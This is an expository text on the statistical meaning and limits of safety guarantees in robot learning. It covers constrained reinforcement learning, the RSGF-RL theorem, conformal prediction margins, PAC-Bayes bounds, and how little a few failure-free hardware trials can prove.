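A policy that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode meets this limit, although it never completes a safe run. A policy that is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the other also meets it, because it has the same average. At 50 steps a second, the first robot spends half a second of every run in the forbidden region, and the second spends 20 seconds there in one run out of 40.

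Even the best policy under a limit on average damage can cause very different amounts of damage from one episode to the next. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which a policy repeatedly chooses between an action that earns reward but causes one unit of damage and another that stops both the reward and the damage. With an average limit of $c$ units, the optimal policy picks the damaging action with probability $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 5, about a third of episodes end with more than five units of damage and a sixth end with none.

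Tetteh and Fleming measured how large this problem is for trained policies. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. For five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, these worst-case averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average over all episodes, so an ordinary evaluation would have exposed them. The mean hid the problem most clearly for one set of policies, which had an average cost of 19, within the limit, but averaged 139 over the worst ten episodes. On simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst ten episodes within the cost limit on average. A low mean therefore sometimes comes with low costs in the worst episodes, but a reader needs the distribution to know when it does.

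The total also doesn't reflect how the unsafe steps are grouped. Twenty-five one-step touches of a shelf give the same total as one push lasting 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

A Level II limit $\delta$ on the probability of any violation during an episode is closer to what most readers expect. This probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cost limit of 0.05 ensures that at least 95% of episodes contain no violation. A cost limit of 25, however, allows a violation in every episode. The two constraints are not equivalent, because a policy that enters the forbidden region in only one episode out of 100, but then stays there for 500 steps, has an expected cost of 5.

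Other methods limit the cost of each episode or the risk of each action. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the total cost to stay within its budget with probability one, and enforces this by including the remaining budget in the policy's state. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action, and a filter applies that limit while the robot runs.

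A high probability in a theorem may also refer to training rather than to runs of the robot. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects keeps its expected cost within a limit. If $1-2\delta$ is 0.99, the selected policies all meet that limit in at least 99% of training runs, but the resulting policy may still be unsafe for a few steps in every run of the robot.

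### Penalties and safety during training

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty for the safety cost $c_t$ from the reward, so that the robot earns $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at each step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot work out the right $\lambda$ before training from the required level of safety. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Lagrangian methods adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

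A fixed penalty also does not ensure safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. This matters if the robot learns on a real warehouse floor, where each mistake can damage a shelf or injure someone. If all training takes place in simulation, training mistakes are harmless and the final policy matters most. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's cost separately from the average cost per step over all of training.

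Some theorems about training only limit the average cost over successive policies. An algorithm that alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 50 and one with a cost of 0 meets an average limit of 25, even though half of its policies exceed that limit. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), earlier Lagrangian algorithms can be unsafe in half of their training episodes for this reason. The algorithm in that paper makes the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than a chosen amount shrink towards zero, but it cannot make every episode safe.

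A guarantee for each update does not necessarily make an algorithm safer in practice. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, solves a constrained problem at every update, and in theory each new policy nearly satisfies the cost limit. Ray and colleagues compared it on 18 simulated tasks with Lagrangian methods, which have no such guarantee for neural networks. CPO's final policies exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as policies trained without a constraint, compared with 1.8% and 2.6% for the two Lagrangian methods, though the Lagrangian methods also earned less than half as much reward as CPO. On one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, CPO had the lower average cost, 19 compared with about 50 for the Lagrangian methods. The ranking evidently depends on the task or the implementation, neither of which appears in the theorem.

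### A theorem, a humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) combines a new theorem of this kind with experiments on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Its algorithm, RSGF-RL, filters changes to the policy instead of commands to the motors.

The policy is a neural network with $n$ adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. Let $V(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so that a policy with $V \le 0$ is acceptable. $V$ can be an expected cost minus its limit, or the probability of any violation minus $\delta$. At each update, a common algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) proposes a change to the parameters. RSGF-RL then picks the closest change $\xi$ that satisfies

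$$\alpha \hat V(\theta) + \widehat{\nabla V}(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0$$

and moves the parameters by $s_t\,\xi$, where $s_t$ is the step size. The hats mark estimates from simulated episodes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. This works much like a barrier inequality: at $V = 0$, the change must not point towards higher cost. With exact estimates and small enough steps, a safe policy therefore stays safe at every update.

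Proposition 2 extends this result to inexact estimates. It covers $K$ updates and assumes the following:

- The gradient of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, and no step size exceeds a maximum $s_{\max}$ that is smaller than both $1/\alpha$ and $\beta/L$.
- The inequality has a solution at every update.
- The estimates from a single episode never exceed $B$ for the value and $\tilde B$ for each component of the gradient. Their systematic errors, or biases, are at most $\zeta$ and $\tilde\zeta$.
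- Each update uses $N$ independent episodes, where

$$N \ \ge\ \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{2n\tilde B^2\ln(4n/\bar\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for sampling error and $\bar\delta$ is the failure level per update. Then, with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, every policy up to update $K$ satisfies

$$V(\theta_t) \le \Pi_t V(\theta_0) + (1-\Pi_t)\,\bar c, \qquad \Pi_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha s_k)$$

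$$\bar c = \zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{(\sqrt n\,\tilde\zeta+\varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta-L s_{\max})}$$

The effect of the initial policy fades with each update, leaving a violation of at most $\bar c$, which depends on the errors in the estimates. If the initial policy is safe, no later policy exceeds its limit by more than $\bar c$. As in the sampling-based theorem above, the probability is over the episodes drawn during training.

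### Putting numbers into the bound

If the tolerance and the failure level are both 0.01, $B$ and $\tilde B$ are both 1, and the policy has 100,000 parameters, the theorem requires about 120,000 episodes per update to estimate $V$ and about $3.5\times10^{10}$ to estimate its gradient. These inputs are illustrative and not from the paper, but the parameter count is realistic, since the connections between the hidden layers of the networks in the paper's appendix alone account for about 41,000 to 164,000 parameters.

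With a failure level of 0.01 per update, the theorem would hold over 1,000 updates with probability at least $1 - 1{,}000\times0.01 = -9$, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. Reducing the failure level to $10^{-5}$ raises this lower bound to 99% and increases the number of episodes needed for the gradient by only 40%, because the failure level appears inside a logarithm. The number of parameters and the tolerance have a much larger effect on the number of episodes.

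In the experiments, Mestres and colleagues simulated 2,048 to 8,192 robots in parallel and ran each for 24 or 32 steps per update. Each update therefore used about as many steps as 130 to 200 full episodes. Training the humanoid to squat took about 590 million steps. A single update with the number of episodes in the illustration would take about 30,000 times as many steps as that entire training run.

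More episodes would not be enough for the humanoid, because $\Pi_t$ barely falls. The appendix lists $\alpha = 2\times10^{-5}$ and a step size of 0.5, so each update reduces the initial policy's influence by one part in 100,000, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. An untrained humanoid will usually fall over and violate its height limit, and the theorem would allow the trained one to violate it almost as badly, even with perfect estimates. For the drone, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the step size is 0.15, so the initial policy's influence halves about every 46 updates. The theorem is therefore much more informative about the drone, if the theorem's other conditions hold.

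### From expected cost to the probability of a violation

Mestres and colleagues found that constraining the probability of a violation directly tended to stall learning. They instead limited an expected cost, designed so that this would also limit the probability. In its simplest form, the cost is $1-\delta/M$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/M$ for a safe one, where $M$ is the number of steps in an episode. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of any violation. They set $\delta$ to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, so even the intended guarantee would permit a violation in one humanoid run out of ten.

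The experiments weaken this argument by discounting the cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $0.99^t$. At the end of a 500-step humanoid episode, the multiplier is about 0.007. The paper's Proposition 4 bounds the probability of a violation while accounting for discounting, but with these values the bound is about 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A humanoid policy that is unsafe in the last two steps of every episode would satisfy the discounted constraint in its simplest form. The paper includes a correction that would restore the guarantee by making the constraint stricter, but its list of rewards gives the uncorrected cost.

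The program adds up cost over at most 24 or 32 steps, rather than a whole episode, and averages over segments that can begin anywhere in an episode. A late violation then counts about as much as an early one, so the program would penalise a policy that is unsafe in the last two steps. This is probably good for the robot, but it means the program was not enforcing the theorem's constraint.

Short segments are also one source of the bias that appears in $\bar c$, and running more episodes does not remove this bias. For the drone, a bias of 0.001 in each gradient component of a 100,000-parameter policy would add at least 0.5 to $\bar c$. The constraint allows a discounted total of only about 0.005 unsafe steps per episode, which is a hundredth of that amount.

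### What the authors concede and what they measured

In section 4.3 of the paper, Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments meet neither the bound on the number of episodes nor the step-size condition of a separate convergence theorem. They call the safety guarantees loose compared with the safety they observed, and say they have no tight bounds on the biases. For crawling, they tightened the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, and the analysis doesn't directly cover a changing constraint. They add in a footnote that their policies can produce unbounded actions, which violates another assumption, though cutting off extreme actions would fix this. They note in the introduction, but not in the abstract, that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions.

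The authors could also have reported how often the inequality had no solution. Proposition 2 assumes that a solution always exists, but when there is none, the program falls back on moving the policy in the direction of lower estimated cost.

The main results are training curves from simulation, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. They show the reward and the share of episodes with at least one violation. The second is the right measure for a claim about individual episodes. In walking, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which PPO did not. On the drone task, it kept the violation rate low and earned a reward similar to PPO's, although PPO had penalties for approaching obstacles. The authors acknowledge that more careful tuning might have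 made PPO safer.

The squatting task compared RSGF-RL with more methods. RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO, and it earned more reward than CPO and nearly the same reward as Lagrangian PPO. But PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the researchers chose the penalty well. They reply that nobody knows the right penalty in advance, which is the objection Ray and colleagues raised. This is a fair advantage for RSGF-RL, but RSGF-RL also has constants to set. Its $\alpha$ for the drone is 5,000 times the value for the humanoid, so the method may replace some of the tuning of the penalty with tuning of $\alpha$.

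There is much less evidence from hardware. The policies ran on the physical humanoid and drone without further training, and the paper provides photographs and a link to videos. In one sequence, the drone avoids two approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues write that it avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but neither the main text nor the appendices give the number of physical trials or failures. The experiments therefore show that the policies can work on real machines, but readers can't use them to estimate even a rough failure rate.

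### Two readings of the same paper

On a favourable reading, the theorem was meant to produce a good algorithm. It explains why filtering the updates should keep the policy near its limit, and in four simulated tasks the filter reduced violations with little loss of reward. Engineers regularly use methods in conditions that the methods' proofs don't cover, and requiring $3.5\times10^{10}$ episodes per update would rule out neural networks. Someone who wants to train a humanoid without searching for a penalty has good reason to try RSGF-RL.

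The high-probability bound on violations does not apply to the two physical robots, because the training did not meet the theorem's conditions. Even if it had, $V$ would describe the policy's behaviour in the simulator. Readers could easily assume that the bound covers the robots, because the title mentions both theory and deployment and the abstract goes from the bound to the robots. The experiments also can't show how much the theorem contributed, since a well-chosen penalty with no supporting theorem achieved similar results in squatting.

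The favourable reading is right about the algorithm, but the sceptical reading is right about the robots' safety. A reviewer could reasonably recommend the paper for its theorem and simulated comparisons, while asking the authors to state in the abstract that the guarantee does not cover the experiments.

The authors could also support a probabilistic claim about the final policy without Proposition 2. If they froze the policy and ran about 23,000 new, independent simulated episodes, they could state with 99% confidence that its true violation rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. For the squatting humanoid, this would take about 2% as many steps as training did. The program would only count the episodes with a violation, so it would need no gradient estimates or bounds on bias. The result would apply only to the conditions in the simulator.

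## Guarantees from samples: do the test conditions match the calibration data?

Some guarantees are based on recorded runs and don't require a model of the robot's dynamics. The best-known method, conformal prediction, uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin. Its proof doesn't assume a norm bound, a slope limit or normally distributed noise, but it does require the recorded and later runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Using the new margin can violate this condition by changing how the robot behaves.

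### From 99 runs to a margin

Suppose a wheeled robot shares a warehouse aisle with a person. A neural network predicts the person's path over the next few seconds, and the robot plans its own path to avoid the predicted one. Since the prediction is never exact, the robot must leave an extra margin between the two paths. Split conformal prediction calculates this margin as follows.

1. Train the network on one set of recordings, then leave it unchanged.
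2. Record $n$ new runs for calibration and give each a score, here the largest distance at any moment between the person's predicted and actual positions.
3. Choose an error level $\alpha$ and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use the score at position $k$ as the margin, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an error level of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 40 cm, there is at least a 95% probability that the person in a new run will stay within 40 cm of the prediction throughout.

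The proof ranks the new run's score together with the 99 old ones. If every order of the 100 runs is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% probability of being among the lowest 95. In that case it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, but the scores and the margin are then large.

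With 18 runs, $k$ is 19, but there is no 19th score. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the margin to infinity in such cases. A finite margin at the 5% level takes at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 it is the largest error recorded. An error level of 0.1% takes at least 999 runs, so a paper that claims 99.9% from 200 runs must rely on a further assumption.

Exchangeability means that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under identical conditions satisfy this, but calibration runs from quiet mornings combined with test runs from a busy night shift do not.

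The margin keeps the person safe only if the robot can find a path that respects it. In a narrow aisle, a 40 cm margin may leave no such path. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) therefore states the standard guarantee for cases where the planning problem has a solution.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over situations. Suppose the person walks straight ahead in 90% of runs and turns in the other 10%. A margin that holds in 99% of the straight runs and 59% of the turning runs achieves 95% overall, but it fails in 41% of the turning runs, which may well be the dangerous ones. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this average property, called marginal coverage, from the stronger requirement that the coverage hold in each situation.

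The 95% is also an average over calibration sets, although a laboratory usually has only one. Another 99 runs would produce a different margin and a different coverage, meaning the share of future runs in which the margin holds. For independent runs with no tied scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance, from which the standard deviation for 99 runs is

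$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{101}} \approx 0.022$$

The coverage a laboratory obtains therefore varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give less than 95%, and about one in 40 gives less than 90%. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, not the lower tail, which determines how often coverage falls well below 95%.

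A larger margin can protect against an unlucky calibration set. If the laboratory uses the largest of the 99 scores instead of the 95th, it can be 99.4% confident that the coverage is at least 95%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration runs are needed for a given confidence level. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, 90 runs are enough. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simpler formula, which would require at least 922 runs for the same guarantee.

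Test runs used to check coverage add their own sampling error, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also describes exactly. With 99 calibration runs and 100 test runs, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A correct method could therefore produce a result of 91%, and a result of 97% does not prove that the margin is better than promised.

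### Steps and whole runs

In the aisle example, each run has one score. Authors can get 4,950 scores from 99 runs of 50 steps by treating every time step as a separate prediction. But a 5% error level then applies to each step, not to the whole run. The error levels of 50 steps add up to 2.5, which is useless as a limit on the probability of a failure during the run because a probability can't exceed 1.

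One remedy is to divide the error level by the number of steps. An error level of 0.1% per step adds up to 5% over 50 steps. This requires at least 999 calibration scores, which should not come from only a few runs. If a person stumbles in one run, the scores from the next 50 steps all reflect that same event, so 4,950 steps from 99 runs contain much less information than 4,950 independent ones.

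Scoring the whole run by its worst moment avoids both problems. With $\hat y_t$ for the predicted position and $y_t$ for the actual one, the score is

$$s = \max_{0\le t\le T} \|\hat y_t - y_t\|$$

The aisle example uses this score, as do Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. Errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. Again, 19 runs are enough for the 5% level. The drawback is that the robot always keeps a margin large enough for the worst moment, even though predictions for a tenth of a second ahead are usually much better than predictions for three seconds ahead.

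Binny and Dixit reduce this waste by calculating a separate margin for each look-ahead time, again from the worst error in each run. Each margin has its own 5% error level. If a plan relies on ten margins, at least one could fail in up to half of all runs, unless the authors divide the error level by ten.

### When the robot changes the data

Suppose the engineers recorded the 99 runs while the robot planned without any margin. They then add the 40 cm margin, and the robot starts to pass people at a greater distance or to wait. People notice, and some step into the gap. The calibration runs show how people behave around the robot without the margin, so runs with the margin are not exchangeable with them. Binny and Dixit call this endogenous distribution shift, because the change comes from the system's own controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses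 in front of a slow car but may decide differently if the car accelerates.

The same thing can happen in an empty building, because the policy determines which states the robot visits. A faster policy may take it to states where a learned model is less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes this point about barrier functions with conformal margins. A threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, so a software update can invalidate the guarantee even if nothing else in the warehouse has changed.

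The obvious response is to record new runs with the new controller, recalculate the margin, and repeat until it settles. Binny and Dixit prove that this process converges if a change in the margin always leads to a smaller change in the next one. If each change is at most half the previous one, a change of 10 cm leads to a change of at most 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and so on. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, their method's success rates were up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

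Binny and Dixit's condition is hard to verify, and planners can easily break it. One more centimetre of margin may make a robot pass behind a person instead of in front, which abruptly changes the person's behaviour. Binny and Dixit justify the condition for constraints that vary smoothly, without such switches. Even where the process converges, the runs before convergence have no guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes iterative calibration as establishing convergence but not coverage after each update.

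Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee for every update, so they add an allowance for people's reactions. If $q_j$ is the margin calibrated under the current plan $\pi_j$, a sufficient margin for the next plan is

$$q_j + \beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|_\infty$$

The last factor is the largest change in the robot's commands at any step, and $\beta_T$ limits how far such a change can shift a person's path. Suppose $q_j$ is 40 cm, the commanded acceleration changes by at most 0.2 m/s², and each 1 m/s² of change can shift the person by at most 50 cm. The new margin is then 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 50 cm.

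To calculate $\beta_T$, the designer needs Lipschitz constants for how people respond to the robot, which data sheets don't list. The allowance can grow quickly with the length of the run. If a small difference in a person's position can grow by 10% per step, it can become 117 times as large over 50 steps. The method also has to start from a margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permissible plan. Their example uses 2 metres, a margin that would block many warehouse aisles.

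Reweighting keeps the old runs but gives more weight to those that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one. It preserves the average guarantee if the weights are right, but they have to be estimated. No choice of weights helps with a situation that never occurred during calibration.

Online methods make no assumption about where the data come from. After each prediction they adjust the margin $q_t$, for instance by the rule

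$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if not. Adding up the changes over $T$ predictions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta\,T}$$

If the errors are bounded, the margin is too, and the last term shrinks towards zero. The long-run share of failures therefore approaches $\alpha$, even if people react to the robot or the lighting changes.

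This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 10$ cm, the margin grows by 9.5 cm after each failure and shrinks by 0.5 cm after each success, so 19 successes undo the increase from one failure. During a long safe period, the margin keeps shrinking until another error exceeds it. Not every such error is a collision, but the margin grows only after it has proved too small, and the failures may cluster in the worst situations. There was also little experience by 2023 with online methods in settings where predictions and decisions influence later data. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that one such method, conformal PID control, had been applied only where there is no such influence.

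Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply the online approach to the problem that SafeOpt addresses, tuning a system without unsafe trials. Their algorithm needs no bound on the norm of the unknown function, but it limits only the fraction of unsafe trials, and that limit must be above zero. At 5%, an engineer who tries 40 steering settings must accept that two may bring the robot too close to a shelf. If the safety measurements are noisy, the limit holds only with a chosen probability and requires a known bound on the tail of the noise. For a cheap robot with a soft bumper, this may be a much better choice than relying on a guessed norm.

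### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

Conformal prediction calibrates a margin after training. PAC-Bayes theory instead provides a bound on how well the trained policy will do in environments it has not seen, calculated from the training environments themselves. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. Their method chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. If $N$ training environments are independent draws from the same source as the later ones, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

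$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C$ is the average cost, such as the share of runs with a collision. $P_0$ is a distribution that the designer fixed before seeing the data, and $D$ measures how far training has moved $P$ away from it. With 1,000 environments, 99% confidence and a $P_0$ that gives 100 policies equal probability, the square-root term adds at most about 8 percentage points to the training cost.

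Majumdar and colleagues tested such a guarantee on a 75-gram drone that had to fly between cylindrical obstacles for five seconds. A tighter version of the bound, computed from 1,000 simulated environments, guaranteed an average success rate of at least 88.6% with 99% confidence. The physical drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the bound but is weak evidence for it, because 20 trials are too few to distinguish 88.6% from a considerably lower rate. The bound also covers only the simulator's obstacle courses and flight dynamics, not the netted area where the drone flew. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the obstacles and a computer simulated the depth readings.

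A success rate of 88.6% would still allow about one failure in every nine flights. That rate is also averaged over the random choice of policy, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed policy may be preferable where safety is critical.

They also derive a bound for new environments that differ from the training ones by a limited amount. In a simulated example, the average obstacle radius was 11 cm larger in the new environments. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 89.0% for training directly on the new environments. The user has to state in advance how different the environments may be, which they knew here because they had generated both sets.

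*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) relies less on the simulator because it uses artificial environments to construct $P_0$ and real ones to calculate the bound. Since the inequality holds for any $P_0$ fixed beforehand, unrealistic artificial environments can make the bound looser but not false.

### A planner that works from camera images

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine conformal prediction with a planner that uses only camera images. One network compresses the images into a latent state, which has 10 to 24 numbers in the three tasks with safety constraints. A second network predicts how an action will change this state. Conformal prediction provides a margin for the prediction error, which the planner uses to calculate a tube around its planned path that should contain the true latent states. The planner then searches for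 a plan whose whole tube lies in the region that a third network classifies as safe.

Their theorem states that the latent states and the commands stay in their tubes for a plan of $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$, under the following conditions:

- At each step, the prediction error score is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error sets at the states the robot really visits fit inside the ones the planner calculated for the planned states.
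- The feedback controller copes with every error in those sets, in a linear approximation of the learned dynamics around the plan.

The conditions do not bound the error of the linear approximation, so the tube could be too narrow where the network is strongly curved. The theorem also covers only a single plan. Plans in the constrained tasks have 5 or 10 steps, while the recorded rope runs average about 80. The theorem divides $\delta$ by $T$ to get the error level for each step. For a 10-step plan with $\delta = 0.1$, that level is 0.01, which adds up to 0.8 over 80 steps.

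The table gives the calibration data and safety results for the three tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must avoid certain joint angles. In Cube, a gripper must stay below 9 cm, and in Rope, two arms must lift a rope over a bump. The last column gives results for the same planner without the margin for prediction error.

| Task | Calibration transitions | Error level $\alpha$ | Steps per plan | Safe runs with margin | Safe runs without margin |
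|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 200,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 98,800 | 0.1 | 10 | 94.3% | 30.6% |
| Rope | 80,000 | 0.4 | 10 | 100% | 69.4% |

Nath and colleagues do not specify whether $\alpha$ applies to a step or a whole plan. If it applies to a plan, the theorem allows the rope to leave its tube in 40% of plans. If it applies to a step, the theorem guarantees nothing for Cube or Rope, and for Reacher it guarantees only that 50% of plans stay in the tube.

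The calibration sets are large, but each transition is a single time step, and half of the transitions were used to estimate the shape of the errors. If the 80,000 rope transitions came from complete runs, they represent only about 1,000 runs. According to the main text, the calibration set was held out, but according to the appendix, the transitions came from the same expert rollouts as the training data. If the network had trained on those transitions, its errors on them would probably be smaller than on new ones.

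A larger concern is that the calibration runs did not come from the new planner. They came from a trained policy for Reacher, a scripted planner for Cube, and random motions for Rope. Nath and colleagues argue that these transitions resemble those the planner encounters, and they keep the tube inside a region based on the latent states in the calibration data. They acknowledge that this limits the mismatch but that the guarantee still assumes exchangeability. They could test the assumption by computing the same error scores on the planner's own runs and counting how many exceed the threshold.

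The safety classifier has its own conformal threshold, which the researchers calibrated on images of unsafe states generated by sampling configurations. The threshold limits how often the classifier accepts a random unsafe image. But the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts, so it may find the classifier's mistakes more often than random sampling would.

The simulated results are still good evidence that the margin helps. It prevented most of the violations in Cube and Rope, though Reacher was equally safe without it. The paper reports 35 start and goal conditions per task, but the percentages for the planner without the margin correspond to 36 runs, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same trials.

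In the hardware experiment, two industrial arms held a real rope and moved it to the goal in the trials the paper shows. Nath and colleagues ran the basic planner for these trials, without tubes or safety constraints, so the trials tested the learned model and the planning but not the safety guarantee.

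## How much a few physical trials can show

Even a hardware experiment that runs the safety method usually includes only a few trials. If the robot completes them all without a violation, a short calculation shows which failure rates the result rules out. Readers may otherwise take the result as strong evidence that the robot is safe.

### Trials without a failure

Let $p$ be the probability that a run ends in failure. If runs are independent, the probability that $n$ of them all go well is $(1-p)^n$. A robot that fails in 14% of runs will therefore get through 20 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Higher failure rates make such a record even less likely, so 14% is the 95% upper bound. To find the bound for any $n$, set the probability equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

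$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The table also gives the bound after one failure, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method.

| Trials | 95% upper bound, no failures | 95% upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
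| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If a robot completes 20 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations in 30 runs for each of four combinations of policy and task. They counted violations using the filter's own calculations. If those counts are accurate, the violation rate is below 9.5% for each combination and the average over the four is below 2.5%, at the same confidence level.

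Each failure in testing means that many more runs are needed to show that a policy's failure rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that it takes 45 runs with no failures to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. With one failure it takes 77 runs, with two it takes 105, and with three it takes 132. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 runs with no failures.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test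 fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by then. The fleet figures are dated, but the calculation still holds, and less severe events still take fewer miles to assess because they are more common. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate.

### Which runs count

The bound applies only to the test distribution from which the experimenters drew their runs, and only if they drew them at random. Starting positions alone can change the result. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. Both policies mostly failed from one arrangement but always succeeded from three others, so a team that tested only those three could have reported a perfect record.

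Runs also have to be independent. Suppose someone calibrates the robot's camera every morning, and on one morning in five does it so badly that every run that morning fails. Over many mornings, the robot fails in 20% of runs. But if the experimenters do all 20 runs on one morning, they have an 80% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a bound of 14%. Spreading the runs over 20 mornings would reduce that chance to about 1%.

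Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw how much a change in the surroundings can matter. One of the shirt-folding policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of the starting arrangements. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65%, a set of eight runs would fail completely only about once in 4,400 sets.

Experimenters should also decide in advance when to stop. A robot that fails in 30% of runs will produce ten successes in a row after about 115 runs on average. If the team films those ten and treats the earlier runs as practice, the table appears to show that it fails in at most 26% of runs.

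A more innocent mistake is to extend the experiment after each failure. The numbers in *CORE-RL* are correct for a team that picks one of them beforehand. Another team might plan 45 runs, extend to 77 if it sees a failure, then to 105, and finally to 132. If the policy really fails in 5% of runs, this team has about a 20% chance of concluding that the rate is below 5%, twice the 10% risk it thinks it is taking. A plan to stop at the first failure or after 59 runs without one is valid, because the team makes the claim only if all 59 succeed. Statisticians have also developed bounds that stay valid however often the experimenter looks at the data, but they require somewhat more runs.

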